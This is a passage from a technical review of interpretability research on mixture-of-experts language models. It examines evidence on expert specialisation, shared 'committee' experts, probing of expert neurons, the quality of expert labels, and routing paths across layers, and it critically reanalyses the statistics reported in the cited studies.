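$T_D$ is the set of top experts for domain $D$. If two sets of eight share seven experts, they contain nine distinct experts in total, so their overlap is 7/9, or about 0.78. Two sets of eight drawn at random from 64 experts would typically share one, for an overlap of 1/15, or about 0.07.

The table also gives the Gini coefficient of the experts' average weights, which is 0 when all experts have the same weight and approaches 1 when one expert has nearly all the weight. If $k$ of the $N$ experts shared all the weight equally, the coefficient would be $1 - k/N$, which the last column shows.

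| Model | Experts run / available | Mean overlap | Lowest overlap | Gini | $1-k/N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 / 64 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.896 | 0.875 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 / 64 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.921 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 / 128 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.947 | 0.938 |

A mean overlap of 0.87 corresponds to about seven and a half of eight experts in common. Wang, Xu and colleagues took the experts that were in the top $k$ for more than 80 per cent of domains, and picked those with the best combinations of high average rank and low variation in rank. They call this group, usually one to five experts per layer, the standing committee. The committee had up to 70.5 per cent of the weight in a layer. DeepSeek-V2-Lite had committees too, despite its two shared experts.

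The procedure keeps only domains whose prompts have sufficiently distinctive routing weights, so these figures do not show that the routers failed to distinguish the domains. Two domains can have nearly the same top experts and still differ in how much weight each expert receives.

### What the last token of a prompt can show

Unless stated otherwise, Wang, Xu and colleagues averaged routing weights from only the last token of each prompt. The paper does not give the wording of the prompts, but multiple-choice prompts often end the same way for every question, for example with "Answer:". If these did, the last token was the same in chemistry as in law, and the model was about to predict the letter of an answer. Routing by current token in the early layers and by predicted token in the late ones would then produce a high overlap between domains, even if the questions themselves went to quite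 different experts.

The reported numbers fit this explanation. All three Gini coefficients are slightly above the value for a layer in which every prompt used the same $k$ experts equally. If different questions had used different experts, even within a domain, the average weight would probably have spread over more than $k$ experts, lowering the coefficient. The committees' shares are also large mostly because their experts run on nearly every prompt. The highest share, 70.5 per cent, belongs to four experts in a layer that runs six, and four experts that always ran with equal weights would have 67 per cent.

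OLMoE-1B-7B provides another check, because Muennighoff and colleagues counted all the tokens in their samples. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that one expert in the first layer had 21.5 per cent of the weight. If loads were equal, each expert would run on 12.5 per cent of tokens and could have at most 12.5 per cent of the weight overall. The load on general web text is not perfectly even, but it is hard to reconcile with one expert being so dominant at every token.

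Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the procedure for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 web texts in ten languages to test whether the result depends on multiple-choice questions. They sorted the texts into four groups: European languages, Asian languages, Arabic, and English with Russian. Each layer they report again had a committee of one to four experts that received between 12 and 66 per cent of the weight. They take this as evidence that the committee is a general feature of sparse routing, but they do not report the overlap between language groups or compare the members with those of the earlier committees, although the published lists make this comparison possible.

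Across the 14 layers in both lists, the committees for web text contain 28 experts. Eight of these are also in the same layer's committee for exam questions, but in six layers the two committees share no experts. Committees of the same sizes chosen at random would share about one expert in total. DeepSeek-V2-Lite therefore seems to have some experts that are prominent on very different inputs, but most of a committee's members change with the corpus.

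Committee membership also depends on how many experts run per token ($k$). When Wang, Xu and colleagues reduced $k$ in OLMoE-1B-7B from its normal value of 8 to 6, only 39 per cent of the original committee members remained. Fewer than 30 per cent remained when they raised it to 12 or 16. They interpret this as a core that can partly reorganise, but the core seems rather weak if removing two of the eight places replaces most of it.

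They also suppressed the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. In one of the last layers, this reduced correct answers from 39 to 3 per cent, raised the share of questions with no answer from 3 to 38 per cent, and left the share of wrong answers almost unchanged. So these experts matter, but the model would probably also fail to answer if their function were to produce an answer in the required form. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically compare this with suppressing other experts.

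Their examples of individual tokens give more direct evidence about what the committee does. Words such as "Which", "What", "Suppose", "the" and "in" repeatedly went to the same committee members in at least three domains, while technical terms went to many different experts depending on context. This supports the narrower claim that some experts process common words and forms of question in every subject, which is close to what the early studies found.

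### Routing while a model writes

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* reports tests on longer texts, including solutions of several thousand tokens. One test used solutions that 60 reasoning models had written to 30 questions from a mathematics competition. The researchers compared how three mixture-of-experts models routed these solutions. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80 per cent of expert use. If four experts had 50, 30, 10 and 10 per cent of the use, the set would contain the first two. They measured the Jaccard overlap between the sets.

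Solutions to the same question by different models had an expert overlap of about 60 per cent, and so did solutions to different questions by one model. The overlap was much higher when one model solved the same question twice. The experts therefore reflected which model wrote the text about as strongly as which problem it solved. However, all the questions came from one competition, so even different questions were about the same subject. The result is evidence against a separate expert for each mathematical problem, but it is consistent with experts for mathematics in general.

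The 60 per cent figure is also hard to interpret alone. If two random sets each contain a fraction $q$ of the experts, their overlap is about $q/(2-q)$, which is 60 per cent for $q = 0.75$ and 25 per cent for $q = 0.4$. When use is spread evenly across experts, it takes most of them to cover 80 per cent of it, so the overlap is high by chance. For the same reason, the 60 per cent figure cannot be compared with the 87 per cent for MMLU domains. The ranking of the three comparisons is the useful evidence here.

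Another test followed a single model, Ling-mini, from prompt to answer. The researchers paired requests that differed in one respect: the concept to explain, the style of explanation, or the language in which to solve a problem. The paired prompts used almost identical experts, as would be expected when prompts share most of their wording. Once the model began to write, some pairs kept using similar experts and others quickly diverged, and the routing of the prompts did not predict which would do so. Any study that stops at the prompt, including one that takes only its last token, would miss this divergence.

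The most extreme case comes from the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, where a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about the history of Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts while the model was reading them. To test how general this was, the researchers kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, choosing those most active on one paragraph they had written themselves. The error in predicting the text of prompts on four topics rose by less than 10 per cent, but it rose substantially when the text included the answers. The other 20 experts in each layer were hardly used during reading but were important during writing.

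This does not happen in all mixture-of-experts models. The researchers suspect it happens in gpt-oss-20b because the model begins its reasoning in the same form whatever the request, so the hidden states in the last layers become similar before it writes anything. Two observations support this explanation. The effect shrank when they removed the markers that format the text as a conversation, and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, which has no reasoning stage, did not show a comparable effect. They were able to strengthen the effect in other models by repeating each input up to 12 times, which made the hidden states of unrelated texts more alike.

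### How the token and domain accounts fit together

An expert can prefer a domain even if its router ignores context completely. The share of a domain's tokens that go to an expert is an average over the tokens in that domain:

$$P(E \mid D) = \sum_x P(x \mid D)\,P(E \mid x, D)$$

If routing depended only on token identity, the probability $P(E \mid x, D)$ that expert $E$ runs on token $x$ would be the same in every domain $D$, but the token frequencies $P(x \mid D)$ would still differ. For example, an expert could run on 80 per cent of symbols and numbers and 10 per cent of all other tokens in every domain.

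| | Mathematics papers | Novels |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols and numbers, as a share of tokens | 30% | 1% |
| Other tokens | 70% | 99% |
| Share of all tokens sent to the expert | 31% | 10.7% |

The expert receives nearly three times as large a share of the tokens in the papers as in the novels, although subject matter has no effect on routing. Suppose that context also matters, and that within mathematics papers the expert runs on 20 per cent of the other tokens instead of 10. The share for papers then rises from 31 to 38 per cent. A domain score combines both effects and cannot separate them.

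Mutual information, which the previous section used to compare experts with rules, separates the two effects exactly. If $X$ is the current token and $C$ its context,

$$I(E; X, C) = I(E; X) + I(E; C \mid X)$$

The term $I(E;X)$ measures how much information the token alone gives about the choice of expert, and $I(E;C \mid X)$ measures how much the context adds once the token is known. Reports of routing by token describe a large $I(E;X)$, while tests with "bank" and other ambiguous words show that $I(E;C \mid X)$ is not zero, and both can be true of the same layer.

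The relative influence of token identity and context on routing changes with depth. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* compares the word "apple" in everyday text and in text about programming. In gpt-oss-20b, the two uses shared most of their experts in the first layer and fewer in later layers. The paper therefore disputes OpenMoE's finding that routing is context-independent, and suggests that insufficient training explains it. Olson and colleagues found that the word-sense gap was widest in the middle layers, and Muennighoff and colleagues found that routing in late layers follows the predicted token. A study that averages over all layers hides these differences.

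Wang, Bhagia and Min found that routing in one ordinary model with 127 routed experts depended more on the kind of word than on the subject of the document. They grouped the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents into 32 clusters by routing probabilities. The clusters matched kinds of word, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, and the tokens of a single document were scattered over many of them. The influence of subject became visible when they averaged the probabilities over whole documents and compared 24 subject domains. Most pairs of domains had a similarity above 0.6, but later layers showed clearer differences that matched human categories better.

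The cosine similarity they use can hide large differences in the use of particular experts. Suppose four experts have average probabilities of 0.35, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15 in one domain and 0.15, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.35 in another. The cosine is 0.85, although the first expert's average probability is more than twice as high in the first domain as in the second. The Jaccard overlap of top experts can instead exaggerate small differences, because it can change when two experts with nearly equal probabilities swap places at the cut-off.

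An expert's label should reflect whether the expert responds to particular words or to a subject. Expert 7 in layer 7 of OLMoE-1B-7B is the top choice for 76 per cent of occurrences of "Lord". If it ran as often on "Lord" in "Lord Mayor" as in a prayer, "religious vocabulary" would be a more accurate label than "religion". Comparing the same tokens across different texts would settle this, whereas a higher domain score for religious websites would fit both labels.

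## What neurons and labels show about single experts

Counting the tokens that reach an expert does not show what the expert does with them. Two studies from the same 2026 machine learning conference examined single experts more closely and reached conflicting conclusions. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts perform narrow tasks that can be described in a short sentence, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, the typesetting language of mathematics papers. Lasy and colleagues conclude that each expert handles small parts of many unrelated fields, so an accurate description has to be a list. Both studied OLMoE-1B-7B, so the choice of model cannot explain the whole conflict.

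### Predicting a concept from a few neurons

Herbst and colleagues started with the neurons inside each expert. They used k-sparse probing, which Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, had introduced on dense models. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from a network's activity, and a k-sparse probe may use only $k$ neurons (a different $k$ from the one in top-k routing). For a concept such as "this token is a digit", let $y$ be 1 for digits and 0 for other tokens, and let $h_j$ be the activity of neuron $j$. Each neuron gets the score

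$$a_j = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=1] - \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=0]\,\big|$$

The probe takes the $k$ neurons with the highest scores and learns a weight for each. If neuron A averages 3.0 on digits and 0.2 elsewhere, and neuron B averages 1.5 on digits and 1.1 elsewhere, a one-neuron probe uses A. If A alone predicts digits well, the network may have a neuron for digits. If the probe needs 32 neurons to predict them well, no single neuron tracks digits well, as superposition would produce.

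Gurnee and colleagues warn against reading too much into either result. A one-neuron probe can fail because the network has several neurons for narrower features, such as one for capitals in abbreviations and another for capitals in shouted text. It can also succeed on a polysemantic neuron. They found neurons that picked out compounds such as "prime factors" almost perfectly in the probing data but also responded to many unrelated phrases in a larger body of text. Another neuron identified paper titles with an F1 above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activity. The rest came from section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen negative examples to lower the score.

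### Experts against dense layers

Herbst and colleagues tested six mixture-of-experts models and six dense ones on 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of LaTeX, 20 elements of program code and 10 simple properties of text, such as being in all capitals. They collected 5,000 tokens for each concept, half of them positive examples. They trained a probe on every layer of the dense models and on every expert of the mixture-of-experts models, using only the tokens the router sent to that expert. They reported the best probe in the whole model for each concept.

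The best experts beat the best dense layers on nearly every concept. The gap was largest with one neuron, where experts often scored almost perfectly. OLMoE-1B-7B beat OLMo-7B, a dense model with about the same total number of parameters and about seven times as many active ones. Mixtral, which activates 25 per cent of its experts, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates about 6 per cent. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparser routing pushes neurons towards single concepts, in line with earlier results on toy models.

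The mixture-of-experts models had many more chances to do well in the comparison. The table shows the number of candidates for each concept, calculated from the published numbers of layers, experts and neurons on the assumption that every layer contains experts.

| Model | Active fraction | One-neuron probes to choose from | Neurons in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 256 | 3.7 million |
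| gpt-oss-20b | 12.5% | 768 | 2.2 million |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 12.5% | 1,024 | 1.0 million |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 9.4% | about 1,800 | 2.8 million |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 6.25% | about 3,000 | 4.7 million |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.25% | 6,144 | 4.7 million |
| OLMo-7B (dense) | – | 32 | 0.35 million |
| Qwen3-4B (dense) | – | 36 | 0.35 million |

Herbst and colleagues split the tokens only into training and test sets, so they apparently used the test tokens both to pick the best probe and to score it. With an even load, each OLMoE expert would receive 625 of the 5,000 tokens, and its probe would be tested on about 156, compared with 1,250 for a dense layer. If every probe in both models had a true accuracy of 85 per cent and their errors were independent, luck would raise the best score to about 93 per cent among OLMoE's 1,024 probes and about 87 per cent among OLMo-7B's 32. Luck adds less when probes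 are nearly perfect, so this effect would shrink as $k$ grows, as the reported gap does.

The number of candidates also rises steadily as the active fraction falls, so the trend across the six models could come partly from searching more candidates. Matching OLMoE-1B-7B and OLMo-7B on total parameters does not remove this problem, because OLMoE has three times as many neurons and 32 times as many probes.

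Testing only routed tokens can raise the scores too. Half of the original 5,000 tokens were positive, but the share may differ among the tokens routed to an expert, and Herbst and colleagues do not mention rebalancing them. If an expert received 600 digits and 30 other tokens, a probe that always predicted "digit" would have an F1 of 0.98 without using any neuron. The best score also does not count digits routed to other experts.

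There is a reasonable case for scoring neurons only on the tokens their expert receives, since the expert computes nothing for other tokens and anyone who studies its neurons can also see which tokens it received. But the score then reflects both the router and the neuron, while the dense model gets no help from a router. The study supports the modest claim that some expert in these models has a neuron that tracks a simple concept among the tokens sent there. It is weaker evidence that a typical expert neuron responds to only one concept, because the search started from 58 chosen concepts and not from the neurons.

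For a fairer comparison, researchers would train a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model with the same number of neurons on the same data. They would probe both on all tokens, treating the neurons of unselected experts as inactive. They would also search the same number of neuron groups in each model and use separate tokens to choose the best group.

### Labels from the strongest passages

Herbst and colleagues argue that if each neuron in an expert responds to a single concept and the expert runs only on related inputs, people should be able to describe the expert as one unit. The argument depends on the inputs being related, because an OLMoE expert has 1,024 neurons and could cover 1,024 unrelated concepts even if each neuron responded to only one.

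To label the experts, they measured how much an expert changed the residual stream at a token by the length of the vector it added, $g_i\,\|E_i(x)\|$. The gate weight alone would not have measured this, because a selected expert can add almost nothing. They cut 2 million tokens of text into passages of 32 tokens, ranked the passages for each expert by the largest value at any token, and kept the top 40. They gave a language model 20 of these, along with the words that the expert promoted most at its peaks, and had it write a label of 3 to 12 words. To find the promoted words, they used the logit lens, which multiplies the expert's output by the matrix that turns the final hidden state into scores for the next token.

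The same language model then scored the label on 20 more passages, ten from the same top 40 and ten that had activated other experts in the layer. Herbst and colleagues labelled all the experts in eight layers of OLMoE-1B-7B, three of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and three of Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 1,100 in all. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, and the average was highest for Qwen3.

Both the label and its test depend on an expert's strongest passages. The top 40 are less than 0.1 per cent of the 62,500 passages in the 2 million tokens. If an expert had five functions and one produced much larger outputs than the others, a label describing only that one could still score perfectly. Gurnee and colleagues describe the same danger for neurons. One neuron responded to a great variety of phrases, but 16 of its 20 strongest examples in 10 billion tokens were German words beginning with "Schönhe".

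The low-scoring labels that Herbst and colleagues examined were mostly too narrow. For example, an expert in layer 11 of OLMoE completes many kinds of short fragments, turning "j" into "jungle" and "An" into "Answers". But 11 of its 20 passages contained "i.e.", and the label described it as completing common abbreviations. With this label, the scorer made no false identifications but recognised only 3 of the 10 correct passages.

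A high score also does not guarantee that a label correctly describes an expert's function. The label "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African", for an expert in layer 9, had an F1 of 0.88. Herbst and colleagues studied this expert in detail and found that it responds to letter sequences such as "iy" and "az" and promotes similar-looking fragments. The label described texts where these sequences are common rather than what the expert does.

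Many labels also fail to distinguish between experts. In layer 4 of ERNIE, 20 of the 64 labels begin with "Mid-word" or "Sub-word" and refer to parts of technical terms, names or other long words. An engineer tracing a misspelt chemical name would therefore have several candidate experts. Other labels combine unrelated things, such as "Numerical sequences and school-related contextual phrases" for an expert in layer 25 of the same model. This looks more like superposed specialisation than a single task.

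### Triggers and targets

A label can fit an expert's passages even if the expert has little effect on the model's predictions. To measure the effect, Herbst and colleagues chose 30 experts at random, ten each from layers 4, 9 and 14 of OLMoE-1B-7B. A language model wrote 20 test cases for each expert from its label alone, and the researchers checked them by hand. Each case had a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word, which it should promote. For example, in a sentence about addressing "the elephant in the room", the trigger was "the" and the target was "room".

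They estimated how much each expert in the layer directly raised the model's score for the target word. In most cases the labelled expert was either the largest contributor or among the eight largest. Being among the eight largest shows little more than that the router selected the expert, because the layer runs only eight experts per token. The other 56 contribute nothing, so any selected expert that raises the target's score at all is in this group. Only the cases where the labelled expert ranked first show that it was particularly responsible for the target.

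As a control, Herbst and colleagues tested the same experts on prompts written for other experts. The expert did not run in 80 per cent of these cases, which they take as evidence that the labels capture what the experts do. But an average OLMoE expert runs on 8 of every 64 tokens, so it does not run on 87.5 per cent of them. If the team checked routing at the trigger word, as the set-up suggests, the experts ran on unrelated prompts slightly more often than chance. The contrast with the matched prompts, where the experts ran consistently, is the more useful finding.

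The labels therefore help predict when an expert will run. The test is less informative about cause and effect, because it estimates only the expert's direct contribution to the output and leaves out its effects through later layers. It also did not involve switching an expert off.

### Evidence for narrow tasks

Herbst and colleagues also compared what experts promote without using any labels. Their specialisation score, mentioned earlier for the LaTeX expert, is a Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares the shares of promoted words in each vocabulary cluster for the expert ($P$) with the average shares for its layer ($Q$):

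$$S = \tfrac12 D(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q), \qquad D(P\,\|\,M) = \sum_c P(c)\log_2\frac{P(c)}{M(c)}$$

They repeated this with 10 to 5,000 clusters. In the late layers of OLMoE, scores were far higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. The LaTeX expert's score rose from 0.049 to 0.349. They argue that experts for broad subjects would have scored highly even with ten clusters, so the experts must perform narrow tasks.

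However, finer clusters tend to raise this score for any expert. Suppose four clusters each make up 25 per cent of the layer's promoted words, and an expert has shares of 50, 0, 25 and 25 per cent, which gives it a score of 0.16. If the first two clusters merge, both the expert and the layer have 50 per cent in the merged cluster, and the score falls to 0. Merging clusters can never increase the score. The 10 clusters did not come from merging the 5,000, so the scores need not rise every time, but one would still expect an increase.

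The large clusters also don't correspond to subjects. One of the ten consists of word stems such as "analys" and "synth", and with 50 clusters, one consisted of three-digit numbers. An expert for biology could promote words from all ten clusters in roughly the usual proportions and so get a low score.

The best evidence for narrow tasks comes from individual experts. One expert in layer 14 of OLMoE runs mostly on connecting words such as "and", "of" and "into" in text about role-playing games. It promotes terms from the games, including "raid", "spell" and abbreviations from their rules. Its score with 5,000 clusters was 0.102 for the words it received and 0.417 for the words it promoted. Its effect is recognisable, but would be hard to identify from its input tokens alone. Case studies cannot show how many experts are like it.

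### Experts as lists of unrelated features

Lasy and colleagues contrast the domain specialisation hypothesis, that an expert handles related categories of text, with the superposed specialisation hypothesis, that it handles categories with little in common. Their argument that unrelated features interfere less also implies that an expert that handles unrelated categories should apply different computations to them.

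To find out which features lead to an expert's selection, they used the routing margin $m_i = s_i - \tau_i$. Here $s_i$ is the expert's score and $\tau_i$ is the score it has to beat, the $k$-th highest among the other experts. If an autoencoder feature $f$ has activation $z_f$ and direction $d_f$, its contribution to the margin is approximately

$$c_{if} = z_f\; d_f\cdot\nabla_x m_i$$

In the four-expert example from the beginning, expert 4 scored 1.5 for the token at (2, 1) and needed a higher score than expert 2, which scored 1.0. The margin was 0.5, and its gradient is the difference between the two experts' router rows, (0.5, −0.5). If the hidden state consists of a feature along (1, 0) with activation 2 and another along (0, 1) with activation 1, they contribute 1.0 and −0.5 to the margin. Without the feature along (1, 0), the margin would fall to −0.5 and the router would no longer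 select expert 4.

Lasy and colleagues ranked features by how much more they supported an expert on tokens it received than on other tokens. They then ran the clustering test described earlier on each expert's top 20 features. On average, these fell into about 11 of the 50 clusters, which is the number expected if the 20 features were chosen at random from only 14 or 15 clusters.

The method may exaggerate how varied an expert's features are. It assigned each feature to only one expert so that the lists would show what distinguishes experts from one another. But eight OLMoE experts run on every token, so a feature for medical terms might support all eight and still be listed for only one. The others would have to fill their lists with weaker features, which may have less in common. Repeating the count without the one-expert rule would show how much the rule affects the result.

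The clusters are also based on the wording of the descriptions, so "closing brackets in LaTeX" and "closing braces in C" might fall into different clusters even if an expert performed the same operation on both. An expert that performs one task across many subjects would then look like a collection of unrelated features.

Lasy and colleagues predicted routing in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b from the features active at each token. The F1 was 0.28 when they used only the single most active feature and 0.79 when they used 128 features. Routing therefore depends on many features, but those features could all belong to one subject. They also compared 16 sources of text in the same model and found that most experts received tokens from each source in roughly the same proportion as the whole sample, though some received a much larger share from sources such as GitHub. This is evidence against experts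 specialising in whole sources, but a subject such as medicine could appear in several sources.

### How well the lists predict routing

The RouterInterp method gave a language model examples for the 45 features that best predicted when the router would choose an expert. These included passages where a feature was active but the router did not choose the expert. The resulting descriptions predicted routing better than the direct methods compared earlier.

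The autoencoder-based descriptions still lead to many errors, with an F1 of 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b. In the version with average precision of 0.47 and recall of 0.64, a reader given 100 passages, 15 of which belong to the expert, would select about 20. About half of those would be wrong, and the reader would miss five or six correct ones. Descriptions based on whole passages, without the autoencoder, had higher recall (0.81) but lower precision (0.30).

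The description of one randomly chosen expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b lists bruises and other medical conditions, the last parts of brand names, electronic components such as diodes, and technical writing from programming, mathematics, science, law and academia. The last item is so broad that it would match many passages the expert never handled.

Lasy and colleagues checked their language-model scorer against two people on 150 passages. It agreed with a person 86 per cent of the time, and the two people agreed with each other 81 per cent of the time, so it seems about as reliable as a human reader. The autoencoder's quality is a greater concern. In layer 16 of gpt-oss-20b, the autoencoder failed to reproduce about 20 per cent of the variation in the hidden states, and that layer's routing was the hardest to predict from its features. Lasy and colleagues suggest that sets of experts, or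 the paths that tokens take through the layers, may be easier to describe than single experts.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies describe different parts of an expert's work, and each asked for the kind of description it ended up with.

| | Herbst and colleagues | Lasy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Examples behind a description | 20 of the expert's 40 strongest passages | Passages for each of 45 features |
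| Form requested | One sentence with the common thread | One description for each distinct pattern |
| Information about the output | Words the expert promotes | None |
| What the test predicts | Which passages are among the expert's strongest | Whether the expert runs anywhere in a passage |

Lasy and colleagues applied the labelling method of Herbst and colleagues to OLMoE and tested it on a wider range of routed text. In this test, 19 per cent of experts scored zero because their descriptions were too narrow, the same fault that Herbst and colleagues found in their own failed labels. This suggests that short labels often describe what an expert does most strongly and omit much of what else it does.

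The test by Lasy and colleagues does not refute the claim about narrow tasks, because it measures only when an expert runs. An expert can receive varied text and still do one thing with it. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether routers group tokens that have similar content or tokens that need similar processing.

Zhou and colleagues partly reconcile these findings at the level of neurons. They measured each neuron's importance for nine groups of text, covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code in different formats. A neuron's importance was the overall size of its contributions to the layer's output, including the gate weight. For each group, they selected the most important 6.25 per cent of neurons in each layer. Across six models, two samples from the same group shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, and samples from different groups shared 15 to 24 per cent.

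Part of the overlap arises because texts in a group use the same experts. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated the overlap expected from drawing the same number of neurons from each expert at random. The real overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher, so the same neurons within an expert matter repeatedly for the same kind of text. For each group, between 13 and 23 per cent of experts held a disproportionate share of the neurons important only to that group, but these experts also held neurons for other groups.

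An expert can therefore contain specialised neurons and still serve several subjects. This would make the neuron results of Herbst and colleagues compatible with the mixed experts of Lasy and colleagues, but it does not support short labels for whole experts. The groups of text are also very broad, so the study cannot show whether the fine-grained features within an expert are related.

### An experiment that could decide between them

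A direct test would start with an expert that appears to serve unrelated inputs, such as the one that responds to both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices. Researchers would sample from all the tokens it receives, including those where its output is small, and select features without limiting each to one expert. For each kind of input, they would find the neurons in the expert that contribute most, switch them off, and measure how much the prediction error rises on both kinds.

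If switching off the herb neurons harmed performance only on text about herbs, and switching off the directive neurons harmed it only on directives, the expert would contain two separate computations, as the superposed specialisation hypothesis predicts. If switching off either set harmed performance on both kinds of text about equally, they would share a computation, and a single description of the expert might be accurate. As a control, the researchers would switch off random sets of neurons in the same expert with an equally large total contribution, because removing too much of the expert could also harm performance on both.

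The same sample of tokens could settle the question about labels. For each expert, a language model would write one description of a single task and another of the same length that lists several tasks. A scorer would use each description to predict which new tokens reach the expert and which words the expert promotes on those tokens. Testing every expert in several layers would show how common each kind of expert is. This matters because the role-playing expert and the expert for bruises and diodes may both be real but unusual.

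## Sequences of experts across layers

An expert that handles several unrelated subjects could still be part of a sequence that handles only one. Suppose expert A in one layer handles medicine and electronics, and expert B in the next handles medicine and cookery. Tokens that go to A and then B would mostly come from medical text, although neither expert is specific to medicine. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) therefore propose interpreting the expert path, the sequence of experts that a token visits from layer to layer. Lasy and colleagues, who found that single experts respond to largely unrelated features, mentioned the same idea but did not test it.

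Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, trained classifiers to predict a token's part of speech from its path, the sequence of experts it visited. Accuracy in six models ranged from 72 to 89 per cent. Guessing each word's most common part of speech gives 91 per cent, so the paths carried a lot of grammatical information, but less than the words themselves.

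### The part of a hidden state that affects routing

Because each score is a dot product with one row of the router's matrix $W_r$, any part of the hidden state at right angles to every row adds nothing to any score. Ye and colleagues separate this part from the rest with a singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a product of three simpler ones:

$$W_r = U\Sigma V^\top, \qquad P = VV^\top, \qquad x_{\text{read}} = Px, \qquad x_{\text{rest}} = x - Px$$

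The columns of $V$ (leaving out those with a singular value of zero) are orthonormal and span the same space as the router's rows. Multiplying $x$ by $P$ keeps the part that lies in this space. Since $V^\top V = I$, we have $W_rP = U\Sigma V^\top VV^\top = W_r$, so $W_r x_{\text{rest}} = W_r x - W_r P x = 0$. The router's output therefore depends only on $x_{\text{read}}$. Ye and colleagues call $x_{\text{read}}$ the control signal and $x_{\text{rest}}$ the content.

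In an invented layer with two experts and hidden states of three numbers, the router's rows are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A token at $x = (3, 1, 2)$ receives scores of 4 and 2. The rows are at right angles, so the readable part is the sum of the projections onto each row:

$$x_{\text{read}} = \tfrac{4}{2}(1,1,0) + \tfrac{2}{1}(0,0,1) = (2,2,2), \qquad x_{\text{rest}} = (1,-1,0)$$

Another token, at (0, 4, 2), has the same readable part, but its unreadable part is (−2, 2, 0). Both tokens receive the same scores and go to the same expert. The expert processes the whole hidden state, so it can still treat them differently.

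Suppose the hidden states barely change before the next layer, where the router's rows are (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). The token at (3, 1, 2) scores 2 and −2, while the one at (0, 4, 2) scores −4 and 4, so they go to different experts. The path therefore separates two tokens that the earlier layer grouped together, because routing in the next layer depends on information that could not affect it in the earlier one.

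Adding the same amount to every expert's score does not change which expert is chosen, so even the readable part contains more than the choice requires. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) removes this common shift by centring the router's matrix across experts. In the first layer of the example, only the direction (1, 1, −1) would remain, and the choice would depend on whether $x_1 + x_2 - x_3$ is positive.

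Splitting a hidden state into the part that affects the router's scores and the part that doesn't also makes it possible to change a model's behaviour while keeping routing fixed. *RARE* (2026) describes a method that steers a model by adding a vector to its hidden states, after removing the part of the vector that would change the scores in that layer. The method also needs corrections in later layers, where the added vector would otherwise alter the scores.

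### Predicting the current expert and the next

Ye and colleagues applied the split to about 2 million tokens in six models with 7 to 106 billion parameters. The readable part cannot have more dimensions than the layer has experts, so it is a small fraction of the hidden state in all six models.

| Model | Total parameters | Experts per layer | Entries in hidden state | Largest possible readable share |
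|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 7B | 64 | 2,048 | 3.1% |
| Granite-4-Tiny | 7B | 62 | 1,536 | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 16B | 64 | 2,048 | 3.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20B | 32 | 2,880 | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30B | 128 | 2,048 | 6.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 106B | 128 | 4,096 | 3.1% |

They then trained probes to predict a token's highest-scoring expert from each part of its hidden state.

| Probe's input | Accuracy, current layer | Accuracy, next layer |
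|---|---|---|
| Readable part | about 99% | about 35% |
| Unreadable part | about 67% | about 65–75% |

They conclude that routing depends on different directions in each layer (the control signal "rotates") and that experts turn the current layer's content into the next layer's control signal. Because each layer sorts tokens by something different, the routing choices across layers would combine into a finer classification than any single layer provides.

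The probes alone do not establish this account. The unreadable part predicts the current expert about 67 per cent of the time, although it has no influence on that choice. It must do so through features that tend to occur with those the router reads, and it could predict the next expert the same way.

If the routers of neighbouring layers were unrelated, on average only 1 to 6 per cent of the squared length of a row in one router would lie in the space that the other reads. The unreadable part would then contain nearly everything the next router uses, even though no expert had put it there. The readable part could also change from one layer to the next while the hidden state stayed the same. In the worked example, the token stayed at (3, 1, 2), but its readable part went from (2, 2, 2) to (1, −1, 0), and these two vectors are at right angles.

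Hidden states change slowly between layers, and engineers use this to predict which experts the next layer will select and load them into memory early. The method in *Accelerating Mixture-of-Expert Inference with Adaptive Expert Split Mechanism* (2025) gives the current layer's hidden state to the next layer's router. A predictor in *Who Should Own the Expert Cache?* (2026) also uses the next router's weights. It identifies 64.7 per cent of the experts that the next layer selects, although the figure for individual layers ranges from 1 to 84 per cent.

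Expert choices in consecutive layers are also less independent than the idea of rotation suggests. An accuracy of 35 per cent is far above the 1 to 3 per cent expected from guessing among 32 to 128 equally common experts. In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) took an ordinary model with 16 experts per layer and matched each expert to the one in the next layer that tended to receive the same tokens. A token's top experts in consecutive layers were a matched pair 62 per cent of the time, against about 6 per cent by chance. Nine layers of routing therefore provide much less information than nine independent classifications would.

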